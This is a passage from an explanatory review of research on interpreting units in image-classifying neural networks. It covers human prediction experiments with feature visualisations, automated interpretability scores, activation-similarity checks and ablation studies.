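| 1 (10 people, 45 units) | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
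| 2 (23 people, 80 units) | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 2 (23 people, 80 units) | one strong | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without reference images, so both kinds of image helped a lot. Borowski and colleagues had included natural exemplars only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. Participants also answered faster and more confidently with natural exemplars. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on units hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones. The second experiment used a different set of 20 units for each way of presenting the images, so some of the difference between its two rows may be due to the units.

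Natural exemplars have an advantage in this test because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test is the right one because people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer natural exemplars for this purpose, but it does not show whether visualisations do worse because they misrepresent the unit or because people find them hard to read.

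The task is easy because the query images come from the two ends of the unit's range of responses. Borowski and colleagues chose them this way to measure the best performance people could reach. Out of 50,000 photographs, the strong query image ranked around 100th, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. The chance of randomly drawing two photographs at least this far apart is less than two in a million.

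Two such photographs usually differ in subject, colour, texture and background all at once, and any of these differences can give away the answer.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that feature visualisations show people what causes a unit's response. If they do, people should be able to use them to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response.

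For each trial, a program took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with a uniform colour, trying every position. It kept two copies, the one that activated the unit most and the one that activated it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, that should be the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

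The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and gave each of them one kind of reference image, or none:

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| People with visualisations | 67% |
| People with natural exemplars, blurred exemplars or a mixture of exemplars and visualisations | 66–67% |
| People with no reference images | 60% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose main object is least covered | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square hides the plainer area | 63% |

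The two rules use no information about the unit, yet they score within four points of people who had seen its visualisations. People without reference images may have used similar strategies, since units often respond to the main object in a photograph.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, visualisations added about 7 points in the covering task but around 30 in the first two-photograph experiment. The two tasks also differ in difficulty in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people learned much more about which photographs activate a unit than about which part of a photograph does so.

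This is evidence against the claim that visualisations give people special insight into causes, at least with this method and these units. The test may underestimate what people understood, because a large square can't cover an eye without covering much of the face. People tended to be more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied between units, with one clearly below chance and a few much easier than the rest. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

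### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks are larger, more accurate and often trained on far more images. Their units might be easier to understand, for example because more units could reduce superposition.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on 767 units, about 85 from each of nine networks. Seven of the networks were convolutional and two were vision transformers. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, others from 400 million images.

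More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, and 30 people judged each unit. The main results use the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check. These checks excluded people who failed obvious trials, answered too quickly or nearly always chose the photograph in the same position.

With natural exemplars, people answered correctly about 80% of the time in all nine networks. Visualisations were less helpful in all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not test visualisations on the transformers because they could not find a satisfactory way to make them. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its visualisations more helpful, but natural exemplars were still far better.

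Neither larger networks nor larger datasets gave higher scores. Most differences between the networks were not statistically significant, and the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored somewhat lower than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but they can't rule out a small one.

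The score of 80% also depends heavily on the query images, which were even more extreme than in the earlier experiments because the program chose them from the whole ImageNet training set. The strong query images ranked among the top 200 of about 1.3 million photographs.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method. They took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations but still took the reference images from the extremes. Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and was lower still at the 95th and 85th. Accuracy with visualisations was close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test visualisations at the lower percentiles.

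A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. But about 13,000 photographs in the training set activate it even more strongly, and the reference images show only a few of the most extreme. The drop therefore shows that people who have seen a unit's strongest images know little about how it responds to the great majority of photographs.

Away from the extremes, people's accuracy fell for almost every unit, and the size of the drop was not strongly related to the unit's original score. Picking the units that people predict best in the easy task is therefore not a reliable way to find units they understand more generally.

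The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at moderate ones, because the reference images would then show the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They conclude that the harder query images should reflect the same kind of behaviour as the reference images.

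A single peak is weak evidence for this, because responses to two concepts can overlap and form one smooth distribution. La Rosa and colleagues found units whose formulas contained unrelated concepts at different levels of activation. But if that explains the drop, the strongest images are indeed a poor basis for a full description of the unit.

Participants never saw reference images from the range they were asked about, so other pictures might work better. A further test could show them photographs from the 99th percentile, with the unit's activation for each, and then ask about other photographs from the same range. This would help show whether the examples were poorly chosen or people can't predict the unit's response from any pictures.

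### Replacing the participants with a program

Human experiments are too expensive for studying whole networks. For *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore wrote a program that does the two-photograph task. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers adjusted to match human judgements.

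For each query image *q*, the program calculates its average similarity to the strong reference images and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones. Call the result *d*(*q*). The probability of a correct choice is then

*p* = σ(α × [*d*(strong query) − *d*(weak query)]),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5 and larger numbers into values closer to 1. The constant α controls how confident the program is.

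Suppose the strong query image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong reference images and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its *d* is 0.3. If the weak query image has average similarities of 0.35 to the strong reference images and 0.45 to the weak ones, its *d* is −0.1. The first *d* is 0.4 higher than the second, so the program favours the correct answer. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

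The researchers compared these scores with the human results from 2023. They used 5% of the units to set α, the only number they fitted. The correlation was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for network averages. Even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because 30 responses give an imprecise estimate of how well people understand a unit.

They also made predictions about units nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. When 236 new participants did the task, they were most accurate on the high group and least accurate on the low group, with random units in between. This is strong evidence that the program predicts human performance on the task, at least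 for networks like these.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, including many transformers. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most predictable units scored about the same across networks, so most of the difference between networks came from their least predictable units. In some networks, a distinct group of units scored just above 0.5.

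In the 2023 data, a layer's depth predicted its score poorly in most networks. In the larger sample of millions of units, scores in most types of layer started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again near the end. Wider layers tended to score higher, as superposition would predict, but Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a factor related to width, such as depth, may explain this.

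An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. After one pass through the training images, its average score rose to about 0.93, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that training first produces simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

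The untrained network's weights were random, so training could not have given its units a meaning, but their strongest and weakest images still differed visibly. Any of these scores above 50% therefore shows that a unit's extreme responses follow some visible pattern, which may be just an accident of the initial weights.

### What a correct choice shows

If participants either know the answer or guess, 80% correct means they knew it in 60% of trials and guessed right in half of the remaining 40%. But they can know the answer to a trial without knowing what the unit responds to.

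For example, participants can work by elimination. If all the weak reference images show corn and one query image does too, the other must be the strong one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023 but replaced the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's response range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to most strongly.

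| Network | Correct in 2023 | Correct without informative strong images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 80% | 53.6% | 26 |

Accuracy should have been 50% if participants relied only on the strong images. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead of the ResNet, by 26.4 points to 23. But this reversal depends on the method of correction. Dividing each difference by the gap between its baseline and 100% gives 23/40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32, almost a tie. With either correction, the original three-point lead is not good evidence that the ResNet's units are easier to understand.

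A participant who answers by elimination may still have learned something true about the unit, because the weak images can show what suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues found such suppressive effects in nearly every channel they tested. But a participant who knows only that a unit doesn't respond to corn is still far from being able to describe what it does respond to.

The strong images can also lead people to the right answer through the wrong concept. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its natural exemplars would probably show birds, so a participant might think it responds to beaks, claws or blue sky and would still choose a bird over a lorry. To tell these ideas apart, an experimenter would need photographs of things like a feathered hat and a plastic duck.

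A polysemantic unit can be just as predictable, because the task doesn't require participants to find a common theme, though they may well look for one. If some of the reference images show cats and others show cars, a participant can recognise a new cat or a new car without finding anything that connects them. Similarly, the automated measure closely predicts which units people will find easy by only comparing images, without forming a hypothesis about the unit.

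In a small comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in score between the units of one GoogLeNet layer and directions from sparse autoencoders. The directions may be no more coherent than the units, or the task may be unable to detect an improvement because people can match images to a mixed set almost as easily as to a coherent one.

People can also predict a unit's response without being able to name what causes it. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly for difficult units, and could not explain how the participants had done it. The participants may have noticed a texture or an arrangement of shapes that has no common name.

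Colin and colleagues therefore tested separately whether people could locate a response and whether they could name what triggered it. Participants saw a visualisation, nine natural exemplars and maps of where the response occurred in each exemplar. Some then clicked where they expected the response in a new photograph, while others described in their own words what triggered it. The study covered directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, so it is only indirect evidence about convolutional units.

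Typical clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Networks that did well on clicking generally did well on naming too. For some individual directions, though, participants could locate the responses but described them poorly, and for others they described the responses well but could not locate them.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions. Some of their confident descriptions fitted the images badly. Colin and colleagues measured that fit with CLIP, which may give a low score to an unusual but correct description. A more direct test would be to give one person's description to someone who has not seen the pictures and ask them to predict the unit's response to new photographs.

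## Whether feature visualisations reflect how natural images are processed

People predict a unit's response less well from visualisations than from photographs, possibly because the network processes the two kinds of image differently. A photograph of a cat might activate a "cat" unit through earlier units that respond to paws, ears and fur, while a visualisation might activate it just as strongly through other earlier units. The visualisation would then not show what activates the unit in photographs.

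### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer because each stands for one ImageNet class, so it is known what the unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and recorded the activations that the visualisations and ordinary photographs produced throughout the network. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

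In each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats (*s*)
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane (*d*)
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class (*v*)

Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which puts a layer's values in order for each image and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then rescaled the result for the visualisations:

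score = (*v* − *d*)/(*s* − *d*).

The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if *s* is 0.30, *d* is 0.10 and *v* is 0.14, the score is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.2.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the layers where it was near 0, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. Two other measures of similarity, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, showed the same pattern.

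The low scores in the earliest layers are not much of a problem for visualisations, because these layers respond to edges and colours, and a picture of a cat can be useful without sharing those with a photograph. In these layers, two photographs of cats may also have little more in common than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, which makes *s* − *d* small and the score unstable. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where this difference was below 0.01.

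The middle layers matter more, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe some of them as responding to parts of objects. If the network recognises cats in photographs partly by their paws, a visualisation that explains this should activate the units that respond to paws. The low scores in the middle layers are good evidence that these visualisations leave out much of what the network uses to reach its answer.

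The rise in the last third is weaker evidence in their favour. The program made each picture to activate a unit in the last layer, so we should expect some resemblance just before that layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can arise along different paths. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that turn images into lists of numbers. An almost white picture with a few optimised marks can match a target as well as a real photograph does, yet blending the picture with the photograph often makes the match much worse.

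### Objections to the comparison

A reviewer suggested that visualisations might score low simply because they are unlike the photographs the network learned from. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other photo collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

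An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations could still be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. That would explain the scores, but the problem would remain, because people use visualisations to learn how networks process ordinary photographs.

The scores may also be lower because the comparison is sensitive to position. The largest layer contributes the value at every position of every map, 802,816 per image, so two images that activate the same units in different places can correlate weakly. The scale allows for differences in where the cat is in each photograph, but a visualisation often repeats eyes or fur across the whole picture, which is a bigger difference. Averaging each unit's map before comparing images would show how much of the gap comes from position.

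The result covers one network, one visualisation method and ten units in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might behave differently. It is only indirect evidence about hidden units, which are harder to check with the same method because nobody knows in advance which photographs should count as their class. A curve detector a few layers from the input has far fewer layers before it in which photographs and visualisations can be processed along different paths, and tests with drawn curves have confirmed that it responds to curves, as its visualisation suggests.

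A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right either. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the check, although the unit does not respond to the cow. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

### Methods that keep closer to photographs

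*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies a version of the check to a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The program changes the photograph to maximise

activation − λ × distance,

where the distance is how far the activations in an earlier layer have moved from those of the original photograph. A larger λ keeps them closer together. The result is meant to exaggerate whatever in the photograph activates the unit.

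Conventional visualisations again scored low when their correlations with photographs were averaged over all layers, which confirms that the earlier result does not depend on one team's measurements. The altered photographs scored higher than real photographs of the same class did when compared with each other. This is less convincing evidence for the new method, because an unaltered photograph would pass the same check without explaining anything, and the penalty keeps the altered photographs close to the originals. When λ was zero, the images drifted towards conventional visualisations and their scores fell.

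A photograph altered in this way can still mislead. Accentuating "school bus" in a picture of an iguana produces bus-like details, although the iguana strongly suppresses that unit. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing the changes only in regions that a separate method identifies as important for the unit's response. In a small test, people correctly predicted responses to similar photographs 58.4% of the time with altered photographs, 55.9% with the unit's most activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The 2.5-point advantage over the most activating photographs is slight, given standard errors of about 5 points.

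*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations produced by real images instead of maximising an activation. The method collects photographs of a class, or the image patches that activate a hidden unit most, and records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to them. It then adjusts a new image until each channel's responses to it have a similar spread of high and low values. It sorts the values before comparing them, so features can appear in different places than in the photographs. Eyes repeated all over the image would produce too many high values, so the method discourages such repetition.

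For hidden units, a visualisation that matched everything in the photographs would also reproduce the background. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. If grass appears behind many birds but does not contribute to a "beak" unit's response, it should have little influence on the visualisation.

Their comparisons extend the evidence against older visualisations to more networks. They visualised ImageNet classes with the frequency-based method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, then asked each network to classify the results:

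| Network | Older method, correct class | VITAL, correct class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | almost 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 (a transformer) | 25% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 (a transformer) | 17% | 90% |

In most cases, then, an older visualisation made for one class activated another class more strongly. Görgün and colleagues ran the older method as a competitor to their own, and different settings might have improved it. But the figures were low in all five networks, so the problem with these pictures is probably not limited to InceptionV1.

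They also plotted the activations in the second-to-last layer of a network for five breeds of dog. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while the older method's pictures collapsed to one point away from all the photographs. VITAL does well here partly because it makes pictures by matching the activations of photographs. The result shows that such pictures can be made, but it doesn't show that they isolate what a unit responds to.

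One of the original reasons for synthesising pictures was to separate causes from correlations, and staying close to photographs works against this. A method that ties its pictures more closely to photographs will score higher on the check, but it is also more likely to include correlated features, such as the grass around a cow. VITAL's weighting is meant to avoid this, and its success depends on how accurate the estimated contributions are.

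### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Even a picture that the network processed exactly like a photograph would show only one of a unit's possible responses. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked how much anyone could learn about a unit from perfect visualisations. They treat the unit as a function *f* that turns an image **x** into an activation *f*(**x**), with pixels and activations both between 0 and 1. They assume that the user has the images that activate the unit most and least, and the exact activation for each. Real visualisations provide less, since the optimisation may stop at a local peak.

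They say that the user understands the unit if these four pieces of information allow good predictions of *f*(**x**) for new images. A very crude rule is to always predict the midpoint, (*f*min + *f*max)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for many broad classes of function, no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

Two increasing functions of a number *x* between 0 and 1 show why. One starts rising at *x* = 0 and reaches its maximum at 0.5, while the other stays at zero until 0.5 and then rises.

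| *x* | Rises at once | Rises at the end | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can think of *x* as a blend of two images, where 0 is the least activating image and 1 is the most activating one. All three functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so a user who sees only these extremes cannot tell them apart. Any rule must therefore give the same prediction for all three at *x* = 0.5. The true value there is 1 for the function that rises at once and 0 for the one that rises at the end, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Predicting the midpoint, 0.5, limits the error to exactly that amount.

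Geirhos and colleagues separately prove that the user cannot even tell whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The functions in the table reach their highest or lowest value at more than one point, but giving the flat parts a very slight slope would remove these ties and barely change the values at 0.5.

A neural network with two hidden units can compute either function. ReLU(2*x* − 1) gives the one that rises at the end, and ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) gives the one that rises at once. Knowing that the network has been trained does not rule out either function, because each is the best fit to some set of training data.

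### What a user would have to know already

If the user knows that the function is a straight line, the problem disappears. Only one straight line passes through 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so the extremes fix its value everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much various other assumptions would help:

| What the user knows about the function | Do the extremes fix its values? | Do they show whether a new value is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
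|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (never above the straight line joining two of its points) | No | No |
| It has a known maximum steepness | Not in general | Only if that maximum is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general | Not in general |
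| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps a little because it rules out functions that rise too early, but even then, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range.

A limit on steepness helps if it is strict enough. In the example, a maximum slope of 1 leaves only the straight line. With a maximum slope of 1.2, the value at 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6, because the function can rise by at most 0.6 over half the interval and must reach 1 at the end. A maximum slope of 2 allows both other functions in the table. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image networks are very steep in some directions.

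The result for weighted sums is more surprising, because a single filter before ReLU is a function of this kind. Suppose two units each look at two pixels, *a* and *b*, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

- Unit 1 computes 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *b*).
- Unit 2 computes 0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *b*).

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when *a* is white and *b* is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are white, unit 1 gives 0.9 and unit 2 gives 0.1. The visualisations show which colour each pixel should be to maximise a unit's output, but not how much each pixel affects that output.

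Geirhos and colleagues note that penalties on the image could remove this ambiguity. For example, if the program fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, and allows negative pixel values, the image that most activates each unit is proportional to that unit's weights, so the two units produce different images. This works for a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, but units deep in a network compute functions that are far from weighted sums.

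### From the worst case to ordinary units

The theorem concerns the largest error across all possible images, including noise that no camera would produce. One badly predicted image therefore rules out a guarantee, even if a rule works well on all the others.

In the worked example, if the user predicts the straight line for both of the other functions, the largest error is still 0.5, but the average error over the whole interval is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for someone who always predicts the midpoint. So knowing the extremes helps on average with these two functions. The advantage shrinks for steeper functions and disappears if the function jumps almost at once from 0 to 1.

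Researchers don't yet know how often training produces units that mislead people in this way. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their examples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they accept that some may be unlikely in practice. Settling this would require knowing much more about which functions networks tend to learn from real photographs.

The experiments in which people beat chance with visualisations are consistent with the theorem. People bring expectations about images to the task, and those expectations may suit the unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the same expectations would fail for another unit with the same extremes, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind a unit is. Still, people beat chance on average across many units, which suggests that their expectations often suit real units, at least for photographs near the extremes.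 For less extreme photographs, accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance, much as one would expect if the extremes left most of the function undetermined.

The theory also suggests that people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human scores. For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs, ran the optimisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. The gradient of a linear function would not change direction at all.

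Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps had somewhat higher human scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the optimisation path from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also tried many path lengths, which makes the one clear correlation less convincing than if they had tried only one.

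Researchers usually look at real photographs as well. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron avoid the problem of different processing because they are natural images. But Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem still applies, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ at nearby points. Photographs from across the whole range of activation constrain the function much more. In the worked example, a single measurement at *x* = 0.5 distinguishes the function that rises at once from the one that rises at the end. Such photographs still provide no guarantee for images unlike any in the sample, but they let researchers directly test the cases they care about.

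Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm what its units do, and always to combine them with other evidence such as photographs. In their conference slides, they say the pictures are best suited to generating hypotheses. Outside auditors need to be especially cautious, because someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations change but its behaviour on natural images barely does.

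## Whether the network uses what a unit responds to

Photographs, formulas and visualisations describe how a unit responds to an image, but not how later layers use that response. The response may even lower the network's score for the class it seems to indicate. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), for example, reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most strongly active features tended to inhibit the classification. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers usually ablate it and measure how the network's output changes.

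### What ablation silences and what it can miss

Ablating a convolutional unit means fixing its whole activation map at one value, whatever the image. Nobody retrains the network afterwards, so the later layers keep the weights they learned with the unit present.

The fixed value is usually zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) also tried fixing each map at its average. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fixing maps at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average. This is probably because many units are already at or near zero on most images, whereas a constant average acts like faint evidence for the unit's concept in every image.

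A unit can contribute to the network's output even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose units A and B both respond to beds, and the next layer recognises a bedroom if either is active. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, so testing one unit at a time would give both an importance of zero, even though ablating both stops the network recognising bedrooms.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a unit's contribution over every possible order of switching the units on. Whichever of A and B comes first gets the credit, so each scores one half. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes Neuron Shapley, which estimates this value for a network's neurons. Another remedy is to remove a direction instead of a unit, which removes a feature from every unit that carries it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after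 a test on a language model, where silencing one easily readable unit hardly changed the predictions. It attributes the result to redundancy and argues that the model does use the feature.

Later layers may also compensate for a missing unit. Hu and colleagues cite research on language models in which later components partly made up for a silenced one, by an amount that varied between inputs. If silencing a unit has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

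A large effect from zeroing a unit can also mislead, because zeroing may put later layers into a state that never occurred in training, and this may cause part of the effect. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, because the sudden change disturbs other regions that depend on it, but the birds recover their singing after permanent damage to the same region.

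### Damage to overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond selectively to one class matter more than others. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, then divided the difference between the averages for that class and for the other classes by their sum. Gale and colleagues later called this measure CCMAS. Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose over all classes together.

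In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

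Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that activate them most, may be misleading. They also suggested that selective units might harm a network's performance. Their result is good evidence that we cannot infer a unit's overall importance from its class selectivity. It is much weaker evidence about units that respond to concepts such as beds or snow, because a concept is not the same as a class.

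A unit can respond only to fur and still be only moderately selective for a class. Suppose such a unit, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, has an average activation of 10 for cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 for the other six classes. Its average over the nine classes other than cats is 30/9 ≈ 3.3, so its class selectivity is (10 − 3.3)/(10 + 3.3) ≈ 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. Research on one feature, edge orientation, gave a different result from their work on classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes experiments by Ukita in 2018, in which ablating units highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating less selective ones.

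### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can also hide damage confined to a few classes. The table shows invented figures for a network that sorts photographs into 100 kinds of place, with the same number of test images for each.

| Class | Nothing ablated | "Bed" unit ablated | "Edge" unit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| Hotel room | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Each of the other 98 classes | 50% | 50% | 49% |
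| Average over all 100 | 50.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% |

Removing the edge unit lowers average accuracy more than three times as much as removing the bed unit. But removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 20 points, while removing the edge unit never lowers accuracy on any class by more than one point. Whether the selective unit matters more or less than the edge unit therefore depends on whether a study measures accuracy on single classes or on average.

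Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that ablating a single unit in AlexNet or ResNet-18 can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also made the network worse at recognising fountains and hot springs.

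In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy more on the class it affected most.

The largest of 365 drops would usually be above zero even if a unit had no special connection with any class, because with only 200 test images per class, some drops will be large by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, silenced one random direction at a time and rotated it back. The largest class drops were smaller than those from silencing single units, so chance alone doesn't explain the damage.

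They also tested whether a unit's responses predict which class ablating it will damage most. They trained AlexNet five times from different random weights. They fitted a simple classifier on the units of three of these networks to predict the most damaged class from a unit's IoU with every labelled concept. On the units of the other two networks, the classifier chose the right class out of 365 in 39% of cases. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, although always naming the most frequently damaged class would do better. This is the study's best evidence that what units respond to is connected with how the network uses them, because nobody has to decide afterwards that a unit and a class go together.

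Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much accuracy on training images fell when they silenced each one alone. They then silenced groups of units and measured the effect on separate images, so the choice of units could not inflate the result. They measured balanced accuracy at separating one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

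| Units silenced | Ski resort, balanced accuracy | All 365 classes, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The network can hardly recognise ski resorts without the top 20 units (third row), and those 20 are nearly enough on their own (last row). The same held on average over all 365 classes. Silencing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while silencing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

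Bau and colleagues also found that units important for many classes had higher IoU scores than units important for one class or none. This fits the distinction between concepts and classes, since a unit that responds to snow can help the network recognise several kinds of place. It may also explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to importance in the earlier study.

These experiments show that the network uses the unit's output, but not that it uses the unit's response to the labelled concept. Silencing the "snow" unit removes all its responses, which might include responses to white walls or bright sky. A researcher could test this by silencing the unit only at the positions where an image shows snow, then only at the other positions. If the first change caused nearly all the damage to the network's recognition of ski resorts, the label would describe the part of the response that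 matters for recognising them.

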